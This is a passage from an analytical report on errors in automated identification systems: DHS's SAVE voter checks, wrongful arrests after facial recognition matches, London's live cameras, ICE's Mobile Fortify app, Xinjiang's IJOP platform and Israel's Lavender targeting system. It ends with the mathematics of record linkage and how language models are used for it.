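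Bad leads hindered DHS more when it tried to build criminal cases, because prosecutors have to prove their cases, whereas a county can cancel a registration because a voter did not answer a letter. By March 2026, DHS had referred more than 20,000 names flagged with the help of SAVE to its investigators. In Minnesota, agents working on alleged noncitizen voting subpoenaed records on about 130 people, and only one had led to a referral for prosecution by late March. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) quotes an email in which the second-in-command at the federal prosecutor's office in Minnesota called the process "dysfunctional".

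### The whistleblower's allegations

An anonymous whistleblower alleged in September that USCIS had diverted fraud investigators to an "Unlawful Voter Initiative" after a single training video. According to a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2026), managers expected each officer to investigate 40 people a day, or one every 12 minutes. Officers had to accept voter data from DHS as accurate, even though training materials said it included many citizens and had been augmented with "supplemental magic".

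The whistleblower also said that managers pressed officers to enter suspects in TECS, a federal database of law-enforcement and inspection records, without corroborating the voter data. This could create thousands or tens of thousands of doubtful records on Californians. These records might stay in the database long after the election, and the people they describe might not know about them.

One person made these allegations, and Democratic senators who opposed the search passed them on. In the recorded Nevada call, a USCIS official said that the agency was devoting significant extra resources to the work and that he had discussed moving 40 more staff to it. This supports part of the account, but the call does not confirm the daily quota or the instructions about TECS.

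### At and after the November election

Five weeks before the election, the effort to find noncitizen voters had not produced any purge large enough to affect the results, as News From The States reported in *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). Errors were part of the reason, since local officials had refused to act on names they knew to be wrong. The 90-day limit and the June ruling also hindered removals, and many states had not shared their rolls. There were also few noncitizens to remove. Even removing all 28,635 people whom SAVE flagged would have affected only 0.04% of the voters checked.

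In Maricopa County, Arizona, SAVE had flagged 137 registered voters, 60 of whom had voted. The county attorney investigated those 60 and announced in late September that 52 were citizens. The other eight had voted at least once in the previous 16 years. Three of them voted in the 2020 presidential election, when about 2.1 million people in the county voted.

Mullin had promised in July that DHS would look at early voters and, after the election, continue to "scrub" those who had voted (quoted in NPR's *Trump's noncitizen voter data remains a mystery*, 2026). Once voting ended, the 90-day limit also stopped applying until the next federal election approached, so states could again search whole rolls under the Supreme Court's order.

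The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded in a December report that SAVE was unreliable but still valuable as a first screen (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*). Utah had used it that way, with staff reviewing each unresolved record before the state wrote to anyone, while Missouri suspended voters before checking.

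## Facial recognition in policing and immigration enforcement

SAVE flagged citizens mainly because government records about them were out of date, which no search program could have corrected. Facial recognition is a better test of whether technology can end such mistakes, because the software has improved so much. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best program in 2014 missed about 4% of the people it should have found, and the best in 2018 missed about 0.2%. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches.

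### One comparison or ten million

Facial recognition software turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists and gives the pair a similarity score. The operator chooses a *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, since two photographs of the same person can get a low score if the light or the angle differs.

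A passport gate makes one comparison, between a traveller's face and the photograph in the passport. Police who don't know a suspect's name have to compare the face with every photograph in a *gallery*, such as a state's driving-licence photographs, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. An impostor at the passport gate would then get through about once in a million attempts, but a search of 10 million photographs would return about ten strangers:

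expected false matches = 10,000,000 photographs × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

Doubling the size of the gallery doubles the number of strangers in it. To return a stranger in only one of every 1,000 searches of this gallery, the software could wrongly match no more than one in 10 billion pairs of photos of different people.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes two ways of searching. In *identification*, the software returns only faces whose similarity scores meet a threshold, so it may return nobody. In *investigation*, the threshold is zero, and the software lists the closest faces, however weak the resemblance, for a person to examine. An investigative search therefore produces candidates even if the culprit is not in the database.

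### What the tests measure

In July 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The threshold used gave a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery. Newer results are better. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another supplier, reported in August that its software had come first in most of NIST's latest tests, including a search of mugshots of 12 million people. In the test with visa and border photographs, it made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 version. NIST ran these tests, but IDEMIA chose which results to advertise.

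Mugshots and visa photographs show people facing the camera in good light. A security camera may record a small, blurred face from above, so a detective who searches with a still from a shop's video can't expect the same accuracy. Better software doesn't remove this difficulty, and it may find a stranger in a large gallery who looks so much like the suspect that a human examiner is fooled too.

Error rates also differ between groups. In 2019, NIST found that many programs were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two Asian or African American faces as two white ones, although the most accurate programs tended to have smaller gaps. If police use the same match threshold for everyone, a program with this fault will return more innocent people from the groups whose faces it confuses more often. IDEMIA says its 2026 software was in the top tier for equal false positive rates, but a police force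 may use an older or cheaper product.

### Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match.

Police looking for a shoplifter searched with a still from the shop's security video, and the software wrongly put forward Williams's driving-licence photograph (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). It offered him only as someone who resembled the man in a poor picture. Detectives then showed his photograph in a lineup to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him. Williams later sued, alleging that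 the detective who applied for the arrest warrant misled the judge who approved it by leaving out information (claim summarised in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*).

The photo lineup added little evidence beyond the software's match. The software had searched for the face most like the thief's, so a person comparing the photographs with the video was likely to choose the same face, whether or not it belonged to the thief.

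Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules for its police, though the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) records that the city did not admit liability. Bloomberg Law's *Facial Recognition Use Limited by Detroit Cops Due to Settlement* (2024) describes the main rules. Officers may not arrest someone because of a facial recognition search result alone, or because a witness picked the person from a lineup directly after a search. They also may not put someone in a lineup only because the software suggested that person. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) adds that officers must be trained, that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used the technology, and that a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

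Detroit's police replied that officers had only general policies to follow when they arrested Williams, and that the department had since introduced a specific policy requiring three independent approvals. Despite that policy, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and detained her for 11 hours. The software had suggested the wrong woman. Security video showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so an officer who compared Woodruff with the video could have ruled her out. Requiring three approvals does little to prevent such errors if all three reviewers judge the same resemblance and none looks for other evidence.

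### Arrests reported in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had identified her with the help of a face search. She spent six months in jail and is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million. The software wrongly suggested her, but if her complaint is right, the police made a much more serious mistake by treating the result as sufficient grounds for arrest without any supporting evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

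Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy that allowed officers to use face matches only as leads, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom they arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. The software had picked out the wrong person, but Osorio alleges that the detective also never properly checked his identity. The bank's records gave the date and time of the crime, so before jailing Osorio, the police could have asked him where he was at that time.

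In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from lawsuits. The Supreme Court had sided with police in *Herring*, which involved an arrest on a cancelled warrant, but Herring wanted a court to exclude evidence of a real crime, whereas Osorio wants damages for his arrest. If other judges follow Meredith, an officer who wrongly arrests someone on a face match alone may have to pay damages.

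Robert Dillon sued several Florida law-enforcement agencies in June 2026, blaming his arrest on flawed facial recognition, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). Even if the software was as bad as he says, it could only suggest him as a match, and an officer had to decide that this was enough to arrest him. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen such arrests in recent years, more than the Federation of American Scientists had counted in March. Both figures are minimums, because people may never learn that a face search was involved in their wrongful arrest.

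Software companies and police departments often print a warning on search results that a candidate match is not an identification. The ACLU of Maryland told the state's police that in most known cases officers had received such a warning and arrested the innocent person anyway. Officers can ignore a warning without consequence. Detroit's rules are stronger because they prohibit certain arrests and a court can enforce them.

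### Live cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police park a van in a busy street and use its cameras and facial recognition software to compare passers-by with a watchlist, which had about 16,800 entries in early January 2026. If the software finds a match, officers nearby compare the faces themselves and decide whether to speak to the person.

Figures for three operations come from the BBC and the force itself, from Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), and from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026):

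| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Metropolitan Police, four deployments on 6 and 8 January 2026 | about 61,000 | 0 | 15 |
| British Transport Police pilot at railway stations | over 330,000 | 1 | 0 |

The Metropolitan Police put their false alert rate at 0.0003%, or about three per million faces. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is a more useful figure because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist. It is also very good here, at 99% even if the only correct alerts in the first row were the 962 that led to arrests. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that none of the false alerts led to an arrest.

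The railway pilot had almost the same rate of false alerts per face, but it produced no correct alerts, so its precision was zero. Either nobody on its watchlist walked past, which would be an extreme case of the base-rate problem, or the cameras missed those who did.

A short watchlist and a high threshold explain much of London's low error rate. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police and found that, at a threshold of 0.6, it recognised about 89% of the people it should have. It gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 people. At the higher rate, three million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts. The police were using a threshold of 0.64 in January 2026, which reduces false alerts but probably also misses more wanted people, though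 deployment records cannot show how many.

Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. The police said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. The probability of such an imbalance arising by chance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more of ten false alerts would be for Black people about 5% of the time, compared with only about 1% if 40% were. Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population, though more in some districts, so the police would need to publish the racial make-up of the crowds they scanned to settle the question.

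A false alert in London usually leads to a conversation in the street, whereas Lipps lost six months. The low error rate has also helped the police extend their power. After the 2025 report, they said they would increase the number of weekly deployments, and a court later upheld their use of the cameras.

### Mobile Fortify

Since mid-2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) have used an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that the app can return the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation.

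The app searches photographs of travellers, Border Patrol's records of people it has caught and DHS's main biometric database, according to *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), the State of Illinois' complaint against the federal government. The manuals that 404 Media saw listed 200 million images in total, while Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported more than 1.2 billion in the databases behind the app. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 200 million photographs would return about 200 strangers, so the app needs a far stricter threshold to be usable.

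According to the Illinois complaint, officers had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026, people cannot refuse a scan, and DHS keeps the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Also according to the complaint, DHS adopted a rule in 2023 that a face match must not be the only basis for enforcement, but withdrew it by February 2025. Detroit had accepted a similar restriction months before the withdrawal.

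The best-documented misidentification happened in Oregon in 2025. Officers scanned a woman they had detained, and the app returned two different names, both wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony obtained by 404 Media (*ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*). Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes that the app relies on technology from NEC, whose software did very well in NIST's 2024 tests, so poor software does not easily explain the errors. However, the version in the app may differ from the one tested, and scanning an unwilling person in the street is harder than searching with a posed photograph.

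An officer's response to a false match depends on the officer's instructions. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner (Common Dreams carried his statement). He did not cite a case in which an officer had done so. But under such a rule, a citizen whom the app misidentified could not rely on a birth certificate to prove citizenship.

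The rule would also cause mistakes when the face match is correct, because the matched record may still describe a naturalised citizen as a foreigner, as many records in SAVE did.

DHS describes the app more modestly in its *AI Use Case Inventory*, which states that the app returns "possible matches" and helps officers identify people faster. Responding to the Illinois lawsuit, DHS spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin said that the department's agents had acted lawfully and that the state could not interfere with federal work, according to ArcaMax. Her response did not address the app's accuracy. The inventory gives no error rate, and it listed testing before deployment as still in progress months after officers had begun to use the app. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that ICE also had not finished setting up a way for people to appeal.

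The app can sometimes correctly support a citizen's claim, but the scan may come after agents have already handcuffed him. In Chicago, according to the Illinois complaint, agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, who had told them he was a citizen but was carrying no identification. They then scanned his face and accepted that he was telling the truth.

The Oregon mistake does not seem to have slowed the government down. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal plan to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies.

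### Do solved cases outnumber errors?

In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, defended the cameras by comparing more than 2,100 arrests with 12 false alerts in the previous year. The arrests cover a longer period than the false alerts, but the 2025 report also shows far more arrests than false alerts, with 962 and 10 respectively over the same twelve months. However, not every arrest resolves a case. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that of more than 1,400 people arrested by then, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. Police might also have caught some of them without the cameras, for instance at home. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology, objected that most people the cameras flagged were not the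 serious wanted criminals the police say they are looking for.

The claim is much harder to check for searches by American detectives, because no national count covers the searches, the arrests that followed and the outcomes. A department that counted every arrest after a face search as a success would have counted Williams's arrest as one until prosecutors dropped his case.

To test the claim, a department would have to record, for every search, the quality of the photograph, the candidates, any other evidence officers had before the arrest, and how the case ended. Outside reviewers would also need to re-examine a sample of convictions, since innocent people sometimes plead guilty. Police could estimate how many suspects the software misses by searching for volunteers whose photographs they have added to the gallery. To find out how many cases the technology solves, researchers would have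 to compare similar cases in which detectives did and did not use it.

Even a favourable result would not justify arrests like Osorio's, because the police could have checked whether he was at the bank without losing any case in which the software had found the right person.

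## Systems without an appeal in Xinjiang and Gaza

American police arrested Robert Williams and Alain Vizcay Osorio after false face matches, and both men could sue. People flagged by systems in Xinjiang and Gaza had no such recourse, so a mistake could be corrected only if the operator chose to look for it. In Xinjiang, a region of western China, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to pick out people for investigation, and officials sent many of them to camps without a trial. Israeli intelligence officers say their army used a program called Lavender to choose men to kill in Gaza.

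### What the Xinjiang platform recorded

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes the phone app through which officials sent data to the IJOP and received orders from it. The organisation obtained a copy of the app, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. They had no password and could not connect to the central system, so their analysis shows the app's instructions to officials but not how many people the platform flagged or how accurate its data were.

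Officials entered details such as a person's height, blood type, religious status and bank account into the platform. It also collected data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe an identity card. Equipment at some checkpoints secretly read the identifying numbers of people's phones.

The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. A few had a connection to violence, such as relatives of someone who had died setting off a bomb. Others were people who seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphone, or had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

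Much of the system seemed to follow simple if-then rules, as Michigan's MiDAS did. If someone other than the car's registered owner bought petrol for it, the platform sent an officer to find out why. The officer chose a reason from a menu, such as a borrowed car, and decided whether the case needed further investigation.

Two of the 36 types were gaps or conflicts in the government's own records. A household could come under suspicion because officials had no number for its electricity meter, or because they found more or fewer people at home than it had reported. When the platform lost track of an identity card, the officer's menu of explanations included "political education" and criminal detention, so the designers apparently expected the platform to send officers looking for people the state had already detained.

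A disputed record could have serious consequences. A woman called Aylin in the report said that an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had used her phone number. When her mother said 11 years, the official accused her of lying and said it was seven. Frightened, her mother got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin, who was abroad.

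### One week in June 2017

The best figures on what happened after a flag come from a secret Communist Party document, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published it in 2019 as one of the leaked China Cables. It covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, where the platform flagged 24,412 people:

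| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials investigated and cleared. Even if all 419 unexplained cases were clearances, they would make up less than 2% of the total. The Irish Times' *China Cables* observed that officials judged that almost everyone the system flagged deserved detention or internment.

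This high rate of confirmed hits is poor evidence of precision in Xinjiang, because the officials who checked the flags were under pressure to detain people and no court reviewed what they did. The same rate in an American benefits match would suggest good data. The document's figures for the four prefectures also add up to 24,612 rather than the total it states, so either the original or the English translation contains an error.

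The party command did complain about bad data. Some people on the lists had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some people were using other people's identity documents, including those of the dead. Officials could not identify certain people, and found public employees and university students awkward to deal with. According to the bulletin, these problems had led staff to neglect checks or do them badly.

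These complaints all concern people officials could not find or easily handle. The bulletin never suggests that the platform may have flagged many harmless people. The only people it mentions clearing are public employees, who had to settle the matter with their workplace and write a guarantee.

The command responded by ordering officials to search harder. If someone had moved, officials in both the old and the new district were to look for them. If the person was dead or had never existed, officials were to pursue whoever was using the identity. Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, added a handwritten order to intensify the checks. Bad records probably kept some of the 5,508 out of detention for a time, but officials still sent 15,683 others to the camps that week.

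Messy records could also create new suspects. Four days earlier, the command's *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) had reported that at least 4,122 people had opened and closed accounts three or more times on the same identity card. It listed this as a clue for officials to examine.

### The reasons given in Aksu

Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked spreadsheet listing more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture whom officials had detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, with a short reason for each detention. Two specialists on Xinjiang judged the list authentic. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, and 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the list belonged to active WeChat accounts.

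Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10% of cases, but accused none of these people of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About a fifth of this group, or about 40 people (2% of the whole list), were listed for downloading or sharing forbidden material themselves. The others were related to someone who had done so, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism.

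Other reasons included reciting the Quran, using Skype, repeatedly switching off a phone and being "born after the 1980s". One man had not paid rent on his land. Another person had lost an identity card, which someone else then used.

Many of these entries may have been factually correct. Officials detained a woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The list gave the length of the calls to the second. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, Ms T's sister answered. The record of the calls was accurate but, like many of the tattoos in police gang databases, it was weak evidence of dangerousness.

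The list omits anyone whom officials flagged and then released, so it cannot be used to calculate the platform's precision. It does show that the burden of proof fell on detainees. Officials sent one man to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". He had no hearing at which to contest that suspicion, since neither courts nor prosecutors appear to have been involved in these detentions.

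An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local offices had been given arrest quotas. Staff then "began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. These arrests counted towards the quotas even if the person was innocent.

The same official said that staff later had too many alerts to check properly. They would ask a villager a leading question, such as whether he had been working in his fields, and enter his "yes" as proof that all was well. These false entries protected people, and they are the best sign that the volume of alerts weakened the platform. However, the evidence for them is one anonymous account of a time when many people were already in the camps.

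### Beijing's account, and what counts as an error

The Chinese government described the camps as vocational training centres, according to a news agency report in the Oudtshoorn Courant (2020). It said its technology targeted terrorists "with precision", and it could cite real attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. In March 2019 it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014, fewer people than officials sent to the camps in the single week described in the bulletin.

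Beijing could answer that the camps were meant to prevent terrorism, so the people in them did not have to be terrorists, but that answer would make the claim of precision impossible to test. If a person can be a correct target without having done or planned anything, no evidence could show that the target was wrong.

Whether the platform made mistakes therefore depends on its purpose. Almost everyone on the Aksu list looks like a false positive if the aim was to find people planning violence. But if the aim was to frighten a population into obedience, detaining a harmless person could serve it, because relatives and neighbours would notice. A former resident told Human Rights Watch that people did not know which apps or websites were forbidden. Others avoided saying anything of substance to their families. Police stopped a man called Alim at checkpoints after his release from detention,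 and he gave up going to internet cafés with his friend.

The bulletin's complaints are consistent with an aim of spreading fear, since for an operator with that aim, failing to reach someone is a worse error than detaining the wrong person. But the bulletin does not state that aim, and it told officials to match their measures to the danger each person posed, which would be unnecessary if it did not matter whom they targeted. Fear also has limits as a method of control. According to theories of indiscriminate repression, people have less reason to obey if obedience does not protect them. Ms T, for example, could not avoid having a sister abroad.

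### How Lavender chose targets

Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that the Israeli army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans for assassination with little human oversight. The article appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, and relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war.

Before the war, officers gathered evidence by hand on each senior commander they wanted to kill in his home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the officers said, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. It did not know who most of the junior members were. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members, such as communication patterns, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. People who scored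 above a threshold were added to a list of potential targets, which at its peak contained 37,000 people, about 1.6% of Gaza's population.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to +972 Magazine, the army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could not catch civilian men marked by mistake. At 20 seconds per target, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

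If 10% of the whole list was wrong, it contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. The true number could have been higher. Officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and the program then marked more police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had labelled such workers "Hamas operatives". If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants. In another common mistake, the army bombed the home of a son, brother or stranger to whom a militant had given his phone.

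The officers said the army tolerated these errors. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one said. Another argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, so the army had to accept the margin of error. Richard Kusserow had defended checking only a sample of welfare matches on similar grounds. An officer who checks only a target's sex has little chance to notice a doubtful case.

### Why accuracy was only part of the harm

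The army often bombed the men Lavender marked while they were at home. Two officers said that in the first weeks it allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Another gave the example of a militant in a house with ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs ten such houses and kills everyone inside:

| | Militants killed | Others killed |
|---|---|---|
| One marked man in ten is not a militant | 9 | 101 |
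| Every marked man is a militant | 10 | 100 |

Perfect accuracy would have spared very few civilians in this example, because almost all the deaths result from the decision to bomb the men at home with other people around them. The 10% error rate still matters, since without the mistake the army would have had no reason to bomb the tenth house.

### The army's denial and later evidence

In its statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

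Both accounts could be partly true, because the statement mostly describes what the rules required, while the officers described what they did. The denial that the army used prediction is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 and stressed that humans made the final decisions.

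Nobody outside the army has audited Lavender. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the anonymous accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, said nobody could fully test the claims without access to the army's systems. The 90% figure comes from an internal check that the army has not published.

In 2025 the same two publications and the Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database of dead militants. Its figures implied that 83% of the people killed in Gaza were civilians, according to a copy of the article on Progressive Hub. Common Dreams reported that the army confirmed the database existed but disputed the figures. The 83% covers deaths from all kinds of attack, so it cannot be used to check Lavender's error rate. The example of the ten houses shows that a high share of civilian deaths is possible even if every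 target is correct.

Later criticism has focused on the law. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found Lavender violated international humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, even a wrong score could help the army justify a strike, as long as nobody outside the army could examine the score.

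### What a mistake cost the operator

In both cases the operator could act on a false flag without having to answer for it to the person flagged. Australia eventually had to repay the people it had wrongly charged under Robodebt, and Detroit had to pay Williams. Nothing in the leaked documents or the officers' accounts describes a comparable consequence for the operators in Xinjiang or Gaza. The drawbacks they mention are practical, such as tired staff and wasted bombs. One Israeli officer said it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on police and civil defence workers. Another said the army stopped bombing junior militants after a week or two mainly to save munitions. Other sources mentioned American pressure and the fact that most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed, but none of them said the army had stopped because of the error rate.

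This is good evidence that a state can detain or kill on a large scale with unreliable data. But accuracy may still have affected how much power these states had. With better records, Chinese officials might have found more of the 5,508 people they could not detain, and the Israeli army might have killed more militants with the same number of bombs. The leaks also come from short periods, so they cannot show the long-term effects. The officer who reviewed targets for 20 seconds each thought the bombing had made Israel safer in the short term, but expected it to help Hamas recruit from bereaved families ten years later.

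## Whether AI record linkage and data fusion remove the problem

Police in Xinjiang could not find some of the people their platform flagged, because those people had registered phones under false names or used someone else's identity card. Better record linkage might have found them. Linkage has improved a great deal since then, mainly because language models can compare records that older programs could not read. These models also make it easier to combine linked records from many sources into one profile or judgement about a person, which is called *data fusion*. If bad data has held operators back, these improvements might remove that obstacle, but only where the errors come from how records are joined.

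### Weighing the evidence for a match

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a way to calculate how strongly the details in two records suggest that both belong to the same person. Their method, which formalised earlier work by Howard Newcombe, was still widely used decades later, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016).

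*Assessing the accuracy of record linkages* (2019) defines the two probabilities that the method needs for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person. It is below 1 because people change their names and clerks make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records match.

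Suppose an agency searches a file of 100 million people for one person who is in it once, using these values:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 | −4.31 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.57 | −4.31 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 1/25,000 | +14.57 | −5.06 |

If all three fields agree, the score is 27.7, which means this agreement is about 219 million times as likely for the same person as for two different people. But before the comparison, the odds against any given record being the right one were about 100 million to 1. The final odds in favor are therefore only 219 million to 100 million, or about 2.2 to 1, so the match is right about 69% of the time.

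Counting people gives the same result. In a file of 100,000,000 people, an average of 100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 1/25,000 = 0.4 strangers share all three details, and the right person has an 88% chance of agreeing on all of them. In a file of 10,000 people, the same agreement would give odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the match is correct.

One more field can be enough to decide whether two records match. If place of birth has an *m* of 0.9 and a *u* of 0.01, agreement raises the odds of a match to 197 to 1, or 99.5%, while disagreement lowers the probability to 18%. A field helps much less when many people share the same value. With an *m* of 0.99 and a *u* of 0.5, agreement on sex appears to raise the probability from 69% to 81%. The real increase is smaller, because the first name has usually already indicated the person's sex.

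*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) explains that Fellegi and Sunter's ways of estimating *m* and *u* assume that fields agree or disagree independently of one another, given whether the records match. This assumption fails for relatives who share a surname and an address, and for communities in which certain first names and surnames often go together. A program that doesn't account for this will produce overconfident results for the people who are easiest to confuse.

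The method also links pairs that score above an upper cut-off, rejects those below a lower one, and leaves the pairs in between for clerks to review. For given error rates, this rule sends as few pairs to clerks as possible, according to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016). An agency that has no clerks, or does not want to pay for them, has to choose a single cut-off and accept either more false links or more missed ones.

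### What language models add

A traditional record-linkage program needs its data in columns and a rule or list that matches "Bob" to "Robert". A language model can match common nicknames without one. It can also find an address in the middle of an arrest report, translate a foreign-language document, and detect that two people with the same name have different fathers. If it has search tools, it can look for a missing detail, such as a former address, instead of relying only on the two records being compared.

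Researchers have for several years tested such models on *entity matching*, another name for record linkage. They usually report an F1 score, which combines precision with *recall*, the share of true matches the program finds. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) cites a 2020 comparison that found F1 gains of up to 35.9% over earlier methods, and a 2022 result in which GPT-3 beat a specialised system on four of seven datasets. Much of this work used product catalogues, which are easier to match than records of people from many countries.

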